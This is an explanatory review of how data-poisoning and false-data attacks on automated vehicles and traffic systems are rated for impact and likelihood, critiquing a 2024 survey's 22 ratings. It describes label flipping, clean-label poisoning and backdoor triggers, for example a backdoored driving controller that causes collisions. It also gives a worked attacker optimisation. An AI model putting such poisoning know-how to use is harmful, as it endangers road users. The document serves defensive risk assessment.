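# Risk scoring of data-poisoning attacks on automated vehicles and traffic systems

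## How data poisoning works in vehicles and traffic systems

Risk scoring means rating each threat to a system by how much harm it would do and how likely it is, so that defenders know what to deal with first. Here the threats are attacks on the data used by traffic systems and by connected and automated vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves at least in part and exchange data with other vehicles, roadside equipment or the cloud. Engineers train a CAV's software on large stores of past recordings, and the finished software then acts on live sensor data and radio messages. Traffic signals, congestion forecasts and navigation services increasingly work the same way. An attacker who corrupts either the training data or the live data may cause a crash, a traffic jam or almost no harm, and risk scoring is an attempt to predict which.

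### What vehicles and roads do with data

Localisation software calculates the vehicle's position. It combines satellite positioning (GPS and similar systems), an inertial unit that measures the vehicle's motion, and lidar, which uses lasers to measure distances to surrounding surfaces so that the software can match them to a stored map. Perception software identifies what is around the vehicle. Cameras supply images, lidar supplies a three-dimensional point cloud, radar measures distance and speed, and ultrasonic sensors cover the short range needed for parking. Neural networks turn this data into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. Planning software uses the list to predict how other road users will move, then computes a path and sends it to the steering, throttle and brakes. Errors in an early stage affect the later ones, so if perception software leaves a pedestrian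 off the list, planning software cannot take that pedestrian into account when it computes the path.

Some components are not trained on data. Localisation, for example, often uses a filter whose equations engineers write by hand. The filter has no training set to corrupt, so an attacker must falsify the live signal instead.

Sensors differ a good deal between makers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of vehicle vision, lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla's current system, against 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi. Corrupted camera data probably matters less, on average, in a car that can check it against other sensors. But *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks from the US standards institute NIST, warns against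 relying on this, because adding further types of input does not by itself make a model harder to fool through one of them.

In traffic infrastructure, the main uses are control and forecasting. An adaptive signal controller estimates the queue at each approach to a junction and sets the green times accordingly. Ramp meters regulate the rate at which cars join a motorway. Prediction models use months of sensor readings to learn how congestion spreads through a network, and navigation services use the forecasts to route drivers.

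Wang, Wang and Ban (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, the survey whose risk ratings later sections examine, sort the data behind all this into three sources:

- **Vehicles**: the readings of on-board sensors.
- **Messages**: what vehicles, roadside units and cloud servers send one another, such as a car's broadcast of its speed, position and braking.
- **Infrastructure**: detectors in the road surface, roadside cameras, readers that pick up Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals from passing travellers, and charging stations.

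The data sources feed one another, which complicates any risk score. A signal controller that relies on positions broadcast by connected cars can go wrong because one car broadcasts a false position, even though nobody has tampered with the controller.

### Two meanings of "data poisoning"

In machine learning, data poisoning refers narrowly to an attack on the training stage. The attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, which causes the finished model to behave incorrectly. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input it receives in use.

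As an example with invented numbers, suppose a roadside system tells cars from trucks by their acceleration. The eight cars in its training data average 2.0 metres per second squared and the trucks average 1.0. The system sets its threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, and classes anything above that as a car. An attacker then adds two false records, both labelled "car" with an acceleration of 0.5. The car average falls to (8 × 2.0 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 1.7, and the threshold falls to (1.7 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.35. The system now misclassifies trucks that accelerate at between 1.35 and 1.5 as cars, until somebody notices and retrains it on clean data.

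An attacker could instead leave the training data alone and make one truck report an acceleration of 1.6. The threshold would stay at 1.5, so only that truck would pass as a car, and the attacker would have to falsify the acceleration of every other truck separately.

Transport researchers often use "data poisoning" for attacks on both training data and live inputs. Wang, Wang and Ban do so deliberately in their survey, applying the term, "with a little abuse of the terminology", to any manipulation of input data at training or decision time. They note that others call the live kind evasion or false data injection. An earlier dissertation by the survey's first author, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023), also counts fake GPS signals and replayed lidar signals as poisoning. However, a later paper by members of the same group, *Model-Targeted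 Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), defines poisoning only as a change to the training dataset.

How broadly "poisoning" is defined strongly affects which attacks a list includes. The summary tables in Wang, Wang and Ban's survey have 22 entries. Six concern live decisions only, three concern training only, two could be either, and the remaining eleven have the stage marked as not applicable. A machine-learning researcher would recognise only a minority of them as poisoning. Traffic engineers have good reason to use the broad sense, which includes false live data, because they care about the jam and not about the stage at which the false data came in. But the two kinds of attack differ in the access they need, how long the damage lasts and how many vehicles they reach, all of which affect a risk score. It is safer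 to call attacks on training "training-data poisoning" and attacks on live decisions "live-data falsification".

### Ways of corrupting what a model learns

A training example usually consists of features, which are the measured values, and a label, which is the right answer. Label flipping changes only the label, as when an attacker marks a truck's record "car". *LFD-IDS* (Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli, 2025) studies this attack in a fleet of connected vehicles that send tyre pressure, temperature and location to a cloud server. The server trains a detector to separate normal readings from signs of a cyberattack, then sends it to the vehicles. An attacker can intercept the readings in transit, or infect the software that labels them inside the car, and mark attacks as normal and normal readings as attacks. In the paper's scenario, the attacker can alter only the data of a vehicle they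 control, but every vehicle in the fleet receives the detector trained on those data.

An attacker can also alter feature values, often only slightly, and leave the labels correct. Wang and colleagues note that this approach has become more common than label flipping in recent research because flipped labels are easier to detect. It also suits attackers who cannot control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks clean-label poisoning and consider them a realistic threat wherever an outside party does the labelling.

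An attacker can use these techniques to make a model perform badly overall or to make it fail only on a few chosen cases. Routine accuracy checks tend to detect general failure, but failure on a few cases may not show up in average accuracy at all.

A backdoor is the most selective kind of poisoning. The attacker adds a distinctive pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples and pairs them with a wrong answer. The model learns the association, so it misbehaves when the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise. In the first published case, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch in the corner of a picture, and an image classifier gave any picture with the patch the attacker's chosen label. On a road, the trigger might be a sticker on a traffic sign. Wang, Wang and Ban also describe a backdoored driving controller whose trigger comes from the physics of traffic flow. When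 the trigger occurs, the car accelerates into the vehicle in front or sets off waves of stop-and-go traffic.

Backdoor attacks are hard to classify by stage. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the later input, to present it. Wang, Wang and Ban's table lists the backdoored controller under live decisions, although the corruption must have entered during training.

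### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the model and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing. The two main methods are then to send the target inputs and use its outputs to refine the attack, or to develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it carries over to the real one. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as how the model is built but not its trained parameters, or the model but not its training data.

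Most of the attacks in Wang, Wang and Ban's survey are white-box attacks, which assume the attacker knows the inner workings of the target system. Few real attackers would know that much about a carmaker's perception software or a city's signal controller. The assumption is still useful for working out the worst that could happen and for giving defences a hard test, but it is much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is.

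Studies also differ in how they use the terms white-box and grey-box. The attacker in Pooranian and colleagues' study can read the training data but does not know the learning algorithm or the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They call this a white-box attack, but it is a grey-box attack under Vassilev and colleagues' definitions. Anyone who scores an attack by the knowledge it requires should therefore rely on the study's assumptions rather than its label.

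### The general formula

Wang, Wang and Ban express all these attacks as one optimisation problem with two levels. The attacker chooses a change to the data so as to do the most harm, given that the victim will then fit its model to the changed data in the usual way:

maximise over δ:  O(V, M, θ\*)

subject to:  δ ∈ Δ  and  θ\* ∈ S(D_c ∪ D_p(δ), M, θ)

The first line is the attacker's problem. The last condition is the victim's, and the attacker has to anticipate its solution.

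| Symbol | Meaning | In the car and truck example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The change that the attacker makes | Two added records, each at 0.5 |
| Δ | All the changes open to the attacker | At most two records, none below 0.5 |
| D_c | The clean data | The eight real cars and the real trucks |
| D_p(δ) | The poisoned data that result from δ | The two false cars |
| M | The victim's model | A single threshold on acceleration |
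| S | The victim's task, here fitting the model | Taking the midpoint of the two averages |
| θ, θ\* | The values the victim adjusts, and where they settle | The threshold, which settles at 1.35 |
| V | The data on which the attacker measures success | Trucks on the road, one of them at 1.4 |
| O | The attacker's measure of harm | The number of trucks that pass as cars |

The attack's effect depends heavily on the bound Δ, which represents what the attacker can reach and what the defender would fail to notice. With a single false record at 0.5, the car average falls only to about 1.83 and the threshold to about 1.42, so the truck at 1.4 is still classified correctly. Two records at zero would lower the threshold to 1.3, enough to misclassify the truck, but the defender might notice a car that never accelerates. Researchers set the bound in different ways, so a "small" attack can mean quite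 different things in different studies. Wang, Wang and Ban usually limit the size of the change, written as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some small ε. Gupta and Passerone limit the number of corrupted examples, and add that the poisoned set must stay statistically close to the original to pass validation checks.

The formula also covers poisoning in the broad sense. The solution θ\* can be a set of learned values, but it can also be a signal plan that a controller computes from current traffic, or a position that a navigation filter derives from the latest GPS reading. For a backdoor, the attacker changes the objective to keep errors low on ordinary data and high on data that carry the trigger. A black-box attacker solves the same problem with substitutes for D_c and M.

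In the attack described by Wang and colleagues, the attacker first picks a faulty target model, such as a classifier that mistakes trucks for bikes, and then looks for small changes to the data that bring the victim's model as close to it as possible. Attackers usually find such changes by following the gradient, the slope that shows which alteration helps most. This often fails in traffic models because they contain hard limits, such as the shortest and longest permitted green time, where the victim's solution can have a kink with no single slope. Wang and colleagues give a simple example in which the attacker's payoff is x + 2|x| and the clean data sit at x = 0. There is no gradient at that point, but a step to the right gains 3 per unit and a step to the left gains only 1, so moving right is better. Their method uses these one-sided slopes, and they prove that it converges on any attainable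 target model. The proof assumes a white-box attacker and the demonstration is a simulation of lane-change detection, so the work shows that physical limits in a traffic model don't prevent the attack in principle, but not that the attack is easy.

### The range of attacks, and the reason for scoring them

Poisoning is one of eight types of attack that Gupta and Passerone count on vehicle vision alone. Two types target stored data (poisoning and theft), four target the model (copying it, corrupting its logic, finding out whose data trained it, and reading secrets from side effects such as power use), and two target the live input (evasion, and interception of messages between components). They find a clear order in the access these attacks require. A printed patch on a sign needs little more than a line of sight, while poisoning generally needs privileged access to the place where engineers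 store or process training data.

Many traffic models learn from crowdsourced data, such as the movements of phones that run a map application. Wang and colleagues observe that any malicious user can contribute false data to such a service. The difficulty of poisoning therefore depends on who supplies the training data. A public traffic feed is easier to poison than a carmaker's private recordings, even if the mathematics of the attack is identical.

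Defenders cannot close all these routes. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that modern cryptography often has. Most defences are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Many also reduce accuracy or add computing time, which is a problem for a moving vehicle. Somebody has to decide whether to spend money next on authenticating messages between cars, vetting training data or adding a second sensor. That decision requires a judgement about risk, which Vassilev and colleagues define as the extent of a threat together with the severity of the outcome. Wang, Wang and Ban make that judgement explicit by rating each of their 22 entries for impact and likelihood. Written ratings can be wrong, but other people can see what they assume and dispute it.

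## A framework that rates 22 attacks by impact and likelihood

Security researchers usually describe a poisoning attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Wang, Wang and Ban adopt this scheme to score risk, using the goal to assess impact and the other three to assess likelihood.

### From a description to a rating

Wang, Wang and Ban sort attackers' goals by how far the harm is meant to spread. Some attackers want to affect one road user, for example by drawing a car off its path with false GPS signals. Others aim at a corridor, such as a junction or a stretch of motorway, or at a whole road network. This scale only roughly indicates impact, since an attack on one car can cause anything from a brief wobble to a death. Impact also depends on whether another part of the system would catch the error. Wang, Wang and Ban rate lidar attacks as only medium impact because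 cars often check lidar against cameras. Attacks on a platoon, a line of vehicles that coordinate their speeds by radio, get the same rating because each vehicle still has its own emergency braking.

The likelihood factors include the attacker's knowledge, which ranges from white-box to black-box. Capability covers the stage at which the attacker can reach the data and whether they alter features or labels. Strategy is how the attacker chooses the false data. It depends on whether they can write the victim's task as an optimisation problem, model it as a physical process, or only approximate it with a substitute. An attack is generally more likely if it is easy to carry out and hard to notice.

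The analyst then rates each attack's impact and likelihood as low, medium or high, using definitions from NIST's 2002 risk guide for information technology in general. Each pair of ratings is a cell in a three-by-three matrix, and attacks rated high on both should be defended against first. Wang, Wang and Ban describe risk as the product of impact and likelihood, but they assign no numbers to the levels, so the result is the pair of ratings.

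### The earlier study of traffic signals

Risk scoring for vehicles was well established by 2024. *Cybersecurity on Connected and Automated Transportation Systems* (Abdo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews a family of methods, including EVITA, which rates each threat to a vehicle's internal network from 0 to 6 based on its severity, its probability and how controllable the outcome is. However, Wang, Wang and Ban knew of only one earlier risk study of data poisoning in transport, *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022). That study and theirs both take the formula "impact times likelihood" from editions of the same security primer for US transport agencies.

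Feng and colleagues consider only attacks on traffic signals. Most signal controllers sit on private wired networks, and traditional detectors in the road surface do not transmit by radio. An attacker can get in more easily through a connected car, because its owner has unlimited access to it and may be able to extract the certificates that make its messages look genuine. The car can also receive everything that the junction and the other cars broadcast. Feng and colleagues conclude that false messages from such a car are the most realistic attack, so they study only the falsification of live data.

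They define the risk to a signal system as

R(Ω) = ∫_Ω F(B) p(B) dB

Here B is one false trajectory, a series of messages that describe a car's invented movements. F(B) is the impact of that trajectory, p(B) is its likelihood, and Ω is the set of all false trajectories the attacker could send. The integral adds up impact times likelihood over the whole set. As an example with invented numbers, suppose only three false trajectories are possible, they add 2, 5 and 20 seconds to the average delay, and each has a likelihood of 0.1. The risk is then 0.1 × (2 + 5 + 20) = 2.7 seconds. A filter that blocks the 20-second trajectory cuts the risk to 0.7 seconds.

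Feng and colleagues never put real values into the formula. They consider likelihood very difficult to estimate because there are no known attacks on signals of this kind. For defence, they assume that every false trajectory is equally likely and equally harmful, so risk depends only on the size of Ω and the defender's job is to shrink it. Their filter first rejects impossible values, then movements that break the laws of physics, and finally whole trajectories that do not fit the surrounding traffic. The argument for shrinking Ω holds only if an attacker gives up when the filter blocks a trajectory. If the attacker switches to one that still gets through, the total likelihood stays the same and the risk may not fall.

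Feng and colleagues measured impact in a simulation that ran virtual traffic through real radio equipment at Mcity, a test site in Michigan. The attacker could add one false car per signal cycle. With every car connected, a false car that seemed to be arriving late made the controller hold its green lights for as long as possible, which raised the average delay by 23.0%. With half the cars connected, the same attack raised the delay by 17.6%, and a false car that appeared to stand at the end of a long queue raised it by 8.7%. They define the attack success rate as the share of signal cycles in which the attacker's program could construct a plausible false car. This rate was 52.4% with every car connected. With half connected, it was 76.2% for the late-arrival attack and 73.2% for the queue attack.

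Wang, Wang and Ban give up this precision to cover many more attacks. They also treat knowledge differently from Feng and colleagues, who count it towards both impact and likelihood. The two works may disagree about the signal attack. Wang, Wang and Ban rate its impact high and say that it can compromise safety as well as efficiency. Feng and colleagues think it would be difficult to cause a safety problem this way, because the controller's hardware prevents conflicting green lights whatever data it receives.

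### One attack through the whole procedure

Wang, Wang and Ban treat attacks on models that estimate and predict traffic as one entry and cite three studies for it. In one, the attacker tampers with selected road sensors. In another, which covers two cities, the attacker treats the road network as a graph and chooses which nodes to poison. The third is the group's own work on queue estimates and vehicle classification.

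The attack targets a corridor or a network. Drivers choose routes by predicted travel time, so a bad prediction can delay many of them at once. Wang, Wang and Ban therefore rate the impact high, even if the attack causes no crashes.

Likelihood is harder to work out. Few people could carry out the white-box versions of the attack, and Wang, Wang and Ban warn that black-box attackers may struggle to fine-tune their data. The attacker can work on training data or live data, and changes sensor readings rather than labels, which makes the attack less conspicuous. The attacker either solves the optimisation problem or approximates it. Optimised false data suit the victim closely but lose some of their effect as traffic changes, which Wang, Wang and Ban associate with medium likelihood. They still rate this attack's likelihood as high, which puts it in the top cell.

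These considerations conflict, and Wang, Wang and Ban give no rule for weighing them, so another analyst could follow the same steps and arrive at medium. The entry also combines attacks that work differently. In the group's own study, the attack corrupts the training data of a vehicle classifier, whereas Wang, Wang and Ban elsewhere describe the two prediction studies as attacks on live readings. Both types of attack get the same rating, although the damage from corrupted training data can last much longer.

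### The 22 ratings

The table gives all the ratings, with impact first. The letters show the attack stage given by Wang, Wang and Ban: T for training, L for live decisions and T/L for either. An entry has no letter if they mark the stage as not applicable.

| Impact, likelihood | Number | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 6 | False GPS signals (L); false data in a car's navigation system; false messages from connected cars to traffic signals (T/L); false data between vehicles and the cloud; corruption of traffic data at collection or in storage (T); attacks on traffic estimation and prediction (T/L) |
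| High, medium | 7 | Camera spoofing (T); attacks on path planning (L); manoeuvres by nearby vehicles that mislead a car's predictions (L); a backdoored driving controller (L); false data to ramp meters; false data from roadside units; false data to charging stations |
| High, low | 2 | Attacks on localisation that combines several sensors; false text on electronic message signs |
| Medium, medium | 5 | Attacks on localisation that maps the surroundings as the car moves (L); fake vehicles on the car-to-car network; false data to vehicles that rely on roadside units (T); delayed or replayed messages between cars; altered timings at fixed-time signals |
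| Medium, low | 1 | Lidar spoofing (L) |
| Low, low | 1 | Radar spoofing |

The framework rates 15 of the 22 attacks as high impact. Six attacks tie for first place and seven for second, so the ranking gives defenders little help in prioritizing among the most serious attacks. No attack is rated higher for likelihood than for impact, which leaves three of the nine cells in the grid empty. The list therefore has no attacks with high likelihood and low impact. Such attacks surely exist, but researchers probably have little reason to publish them.

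The scale of an attack's goal seems to strongly influence its impact rating. All seven attacks whose goal can extend to a whole network are rated high impact, compared with only eight of the other 15.

The table's single low-impact rating, for radar, looks like a mistake. Wang, Wang and Ban write that successful attacks on cameras and radars could have high impact, and they give ultrasonic parking sensors as the example of low impact. But the study they cite for ultrasonic sensors is the radar study. If radar is rated high, like cameras, 16 of the 22 attacks have high impact and none has low impact.

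### How much of the list is training-data poisoning

The survey marks at most five of the 22 attacks as corrupting training data and at most eight as falsifying live data, with two counted in both groups. Most of the unmarked attacks clearly involve live data too, such as false radar signals or replayed messages between cars. Two attacks, changing the timings of a fixed-time signal and changing the text on a message sign, are hard to call data poisoning in any sense because they alter what the equipment does, not the data it learns from or measures.

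Wang, Wang and Ban mark some attacks as training attacks on doubtful grounds, citing studies of live-data falsification. They mark camera spoofing as a training attack with flipped labels, but one of the two studies they cite involves blinding cameras with light. They also mark false data sent to vehicles that rely on roadside units as a training attack, but one study they cite involves falsifying a car's messages while vehicles merge from a ramp. Even counting the backdoored controller, which they mark as a live-data attack, only a handful of entries concern training-data poisoning, too few to show whether it is generally a higher or lower risk than live-data falsification.

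### How firm the ratings are

Wang, Wang and Ban put the ratings in an appendix and call them tentative. They describe the assessment as qualitative and conceptual, and expect the results to change once researchers can evaluate the attacks quantitatively with real-world data. They admit that the framework is subjective, because there is little support for it in existing studies or historical records. Most of these attacks exist only in research, and researchers have tried most of those on vehicles mainly in simulation. Harm can also spread from one part of a traffic system to another, and the same attack may do more damage at rush hour than at night. Wang, Wang and Ban suggest improving the ratings through realistic simulations of whole traffic systems, and through data sharing between agencies and companies that would allow measured thresholds for each level.

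The research behind the entries is also uneven, even in the top cell. For false messages to traffic signals, Wang, Wang and Ban cite four studies of that attack. For false data in navigation systems, they cite only a 2019 review. For the entry on vehicles and the cloud, they cite another review and a 2009 paper about information leakage in commercial clouds, which is a different problem from false data. Their sources for corrupted traffic data are five research papers and a 2014 newspaper article on whether hackers had got into New York's traffic lights. A "high" in the table may therefore reflect measured harm or only a plausible argument that harm would follow.

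### Use of the framework since 2024

Wang, Wang and Ban posted the survey in July 2024. Researchers have cited it, but there is little sign that anyone has applied, tested or revised its ratings. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) mentions the survey in a sentence on related work. The 2025 paper on model-targeted poisoning by Wang and colleagues, which shares authors with the survey, cites it for examples of attacks. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the impact of training-data poisoning from experiments and a dependency graph.

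Gupta and Passerone also cite the survey but make their own comparison of attacks on vehicle vision. They judge live sensor input, rather than training data, to be the most exposed part of such a system. This seems at odds with the ratings, where three of the six attacks in the top cell can involve corrupted training data. The findings probably differ because those three attacks target traffic data, which often come from the public, rather than a car's perception software.

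Noruzoliaee and Nazari (2025), in *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)*, raise a more basic doubt about risk scoring. They sort attacks by much the same three scales (vehicle, corridor and network), but they argue that risk models built on past data suit natural hazards, whose patterns are fairly stable, better than attackers, who adapt and find unknown weaknesses. They would put more effort into systems that keep working during an attack and recover afterwards. If they are right, the real-world data that Wang, Wang and Ban hope for would improve the impact ratings more than the likelihood ratings, because a jam of a given size does about the same harm whoever causes it, while past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones.

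## What counts as impact

Impact is the harm that follows if an attack succeeds. The difficulty of an attack belongs under likelihood, so an attack that almost nobody could carry out can still have a high impact. Harm is often hard to observe, but substitutes that are easier to state or calculate, such as the attacker's goal, the model's loss of accuracy or the number of people affected, can differ widely from it.

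### Goals, errors and harm

*Implications of traffic signal cybersecurity on potential deliberate traffic disruptions* (Perrine, Levin and colleagues, 2019) mentions an earlier simulation in which an attacker tampers with ramp meters to clear a path along a motorway for one car. The attacker wants a fast journey or an escape from the police, and the impact is the delay to everybody else.

Feng and colleagues propose three measures of impact for attacks on traffic signals, each matched to an attacker's objective: the number of potential crashes or conflicts (near misses) if the aim is to endanger people, the total delay added across the network if it is to slow traffic, and personal travel time if it is to gain some personal benefit. This matching is awkward for a defender because, when the attacker wants a faster trip, personal travel time measures how well the attack worked but not how much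 harm it did. Wang, Wang and Ban repeat the list with "individual" in place of "personal", so that the measure can also cover a victim's delay. It would be safer still to calculate all three for every attack, whatever the motive.

Loss of accuracy is a popular substitute because researchers can compute it without simulating traffic, but harm does not rise steadily with error. In Feng and colleagues' queue attack, the false car makes the controller estimate that 15 cars are waiting at a junction. Each car needs about two seconds of green, so the controller allows 30 seconds, its maximum. A false queue of 30 cars would double the error without lengthening the green light. A small error can also do a lot of harm if it leads a navigation service to send thousands of drivers down an already congested road.

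### Three levels written for organisations

Wang, Wang and Ban take their impact levels from the 2002 guide by NIST. An attack reaches a level if it may have any one of the effects in that row:

| Level | Assets | People | The organisation's mission, reputation or interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Very costly loss of major assets | Death or serious injury | Serious harm |
| Medium | Costly loss | Injury | Harm |
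| Low | Some loss | (none listed) | Noticeable effect |

The guide tells analysts to interview the owners of a system, who are responsible for setting its impact level. That works well when the owner bears the loss, as a company does when it loses customer records, but in traffic the loss usually falls on other people.

Perrine and colleagues simulated a morning rush hour in central Austin, Texas, with 62,836 trips and 26 traffic signals out of action. Valuing time at about $14 an hour, they estimated that the outage cost $750,000, or roughly $12 per trip. Nobody loses an asset, and the city does not pay the $750,000. An analyst could still rate the impact as high, but only by arguing that the attack seriously harms the city's mission of keeping traffic moving. A navigation company whose forecasts caused a similar jam might not think its own mission had suffered much. NIST's online glossary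 also lists a broader definition of impact, which includes effects on individuals, other organisations and the nation. This definition suits traffic better because it covers harm to drivers.

The levels also lack thresholds. Wang, Wang and Ban describe a simulated attack on charging stations in New York that cost electric taxi drivers 11% of their weekly revenue, and they rate false data to charging stations as high impact. It is hard to say whether that loss is a "highly costly loss of major tangible assets" or just a costly one.

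The word "may" in the guide's definitions also widens the top level, because almost any attack that misleads a moving car may kill someone. Taken literally, the definitions would put nearly every attack on driving at that level, which probably helps explain why 15 of the 22 ratings are high. They would also put lidar spoofing there, although Wang, Wang and Ban rate it medium.

### Scale and severity

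The scale of an attack is the number of people it affects, and its severity is how badly it affects each of them. Delaying 60,000 drivers by one minute each adds up to 1,000 hours, as does delaying 500 drivers by two hours each, but the second attack is much more likely to make somebody miss a flight or a hospital appointment. A delay can also endanger lives if the jam traps an ambulance.

Wang, Wang and Ban's classification of goals captures only scale. The Austin simulation partly supports using scale as a rough guide to harm. An attacker who disabled the busiest junctions first had to disable 26 signals to cause $750,000 of delay. An attacker who chose junctions to reach as many different vehicles as possible caused almost as much with seven. However, harm did not grow in proportion to the size of the attack. Disabling the 100 busiest signals instead of 26 raised the cost by less than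 a quarter, to $920,000, because the network was already jammed.

### Where safeguards belong

Wang, Wang and Ban rate the impact of an attack lower when a safeguard exists, such as cameras that check lidar or emergency brakes in a platoon. They also rate it lower for fixed-time signals, because a faulty controller switches to flashing red and drivers treat the junction as a four-way stop.

Behfarnia and Eslami (2019), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs*, take the opposite view. They hold that safeguards change only the likelihood of an attack, while the function of the component determines the attack's impact. In their example of false GPS signals, they keep the impact at 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1 as they add methods of detecting the signals. The estimated likelihood of a successful attack falls from 5.3% with one method to below 0.01% with six.

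The 2002 guide supports both views and may be where the confusion began. Its likelihood levels depend partly on whether controls are in place to stop the attack. Elsewhere it describes controls as reducing impact. It then lists the adequacy of controls as a third factor in risk, alongside likelihood and impact.

An analyst who follows all of this advice can easily count a safeguard twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting a platoon to act on false messages. Without emergency brakes, the platoon would then crash, causing a harm of 100. The brakes prevent the crash and all harm four times out of five. The average harm per attempt is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10.

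| Where the analyst counts the brakes | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In impact only | 0.5 (the platoon acts on the messages) | 20 (average harm once it does) | 10 |
| In likelihood only | 0.1 (a crash happens) | 100 (harm of a crash) | 10 |
| In both | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

Either view gives the right answer if the analyst uses it throughout, but mixing them makes the risk look five times smaller than it is. The mistake is harder to spot with ratings such as "medium" and "low", because there is no arithmetic to check.

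The disagreement is about what it means for an attack to succeed. Behfarnia and Eslami count an attack as successful when false signals get past every safeguard. This suits their example, in which every safeguard is meant to detect false signals before the car relies on them. It also makes safeguards easy to compare and keeps in view what would happen if they all failed. That matters because attackers can defeat safeguards. Wang, Wang and Ban cite a study in which false GPS signals misled a localisation system that combined several sensors, though designers had hoped the extra sensors would protect it.

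But some safeguards act only after the false data have taken effect, and they change the kind of harm. Emergency brakes may turn a collision into a sudden stop, which can still hurt passengers and hold up the traffic behind. If safeguards could lower only the likelihood score, the analyst would have to treat the sudden stop as a failed attack with no impact. Stopped vehicles can disrupt traffic even without an attacker. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams in a storm because they could not get through flooded streets.

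A workable compromise is to count an attack as successful once the vehicle or controller acts on the false data. Safeguards that work before that point would then lower likelihood, and those that work after it would lower impact. Emergency brakes and flashing red lights would lower impact, as Wang, Wang and Ban treat them. Cameras that expose a false lidar reading before the car reacts would instead lower likelihood, so the impact of lidar spoofing would rise from medium to high.

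That change would also remove an inconsistency. Wang, Wang and Ban lower the impact rating of lidar attacks because of the extra sensors, but they do not seem to do the same for attacks on localisation that combines several sensors, which they rate as high impact and low likelihood. It is not clear that they counted the cameras twice, because they doubt that lidar attacks will succeed on the grounds that attackers must proceed by trial and error and can only approximate the system. But their definition of likelihood includes controls, so another analyst applying it could well count the cameras again.

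### Safety, delay and money in one rating

Flashing red lights protect people but slow traffic. In Perrine and colleagues' study, one of the two that Wang, Wang and Ban cite for attacks on fixed-time signals, the flashing red is itself the harm. An attacker disables the controllers, the hardware switches the lights to flashing red, and every affected junction becomes a four-way stop. With 26 signals in this state, total travel time in the simulation more than quadruples. This probably overstates the delay, since the simulated drivers keep to their usual routes and nobody repairs a signal during the rush hour. Even so, a medium rating may be about right for safety but too low for delay.

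The safeguard does not cover every danger either. Perrine and colleagues point out that an attacker could leave a controller running but hold one light green indefinitely. This creates no conflicting green lights, so the hardware does not intervene. Drivers on the other roads may eventually lose patience and cross on red.

The impact also depends on the method of attack. *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, a news article from the University of Minnesota's transport research centre, CTS, describes a simulation of four junctions in which false vehicle counts quickly degraded the performance of a controller that had learned its timings by trial and error. The same false data had no effect on a fixed-time controller, which does not use live data. Falsifying traffic counts can therefore have no effect on fixed-time signals, while taking over their controllers can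 bring a city centre to a halt.

Analysts can combine different kinds of harm in several ways. The 2002 guide in effect rates an event by its most severe harm, because any single effect is enough to reach a level. This ensures that a possible death always counts as high impact, but it puts a fatal crash and a very expensive traffic jam in the same class.

Behfarnia and Eslami seem to average the ratings for four kinds of harm. They rate false GPS signals as high for safety and privacy and medium for financial and operational harm. If high is worth 3 and medium 2, the total is 10 out of a possible 12, which gives their figure of 0.833. Averaging can produce strange results. An attack rated high for safety and "none" for everything else would score only 0.25, while an attack that could not hurt anyone but was rated high on the other three would score 0.75.

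Perrine and colleagues convert delay into money, which lets them add up different harms, but their total leaves out crashes, emissions and lost business. Including crashes would require a price for injuries and deaths, and the ranking of attacks would then depend heavily on that price.

The alternative is to assess each harm separately. *Vehicle Security* (Kelarestaghi, Foruhandeh and colleagues, 2018) does this for attacks on a car's internal network, placing each consequence on a grid of impact and likelihood. Injuries, monetary loss, loss of privacy and driver distraction are rated high risk, while congestion and loss of public trust are rated medium. Because the grid ranks consequences rather than attacks, a defender cannot use it to decide which attack to deal with first. Rating each attack separately for safety, delay and money would help with that decision, and the car industry's own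 standard takes a similar approach with four categories of harm. However, the table would be longer, and it would not settle which attack ranks higher when one is worse for safety and another for delay.

### Worst case and average

Even a single kind of harm can vary greatly between victims. When Perrine and colleagues disabled the 100 busiest signals in their simulation, the average trip took about an hour longer. Most drivers lost up to 100 minutes, but some lost several hours, and people who set out from the city centre lost almost no time. A rating based on the average would not reflect the delays of the worst-affected drivers.

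Averaging over possible attacks also underestimates the harm from an attacker who has studied the traffic, though it gives a fair estimate for a careless one. For defence, Feng and colleagues treat every false trajectory as equally likely, but a competent attacker would choose one of the most harmful. Perrine and colleagues simulated disabling randomly chosen signals 30 times for each number of signals and averaged the results. With fewer than 20 signals disabled, delay rose faster when the attacker picked the busiest junctions than when the choice was random.

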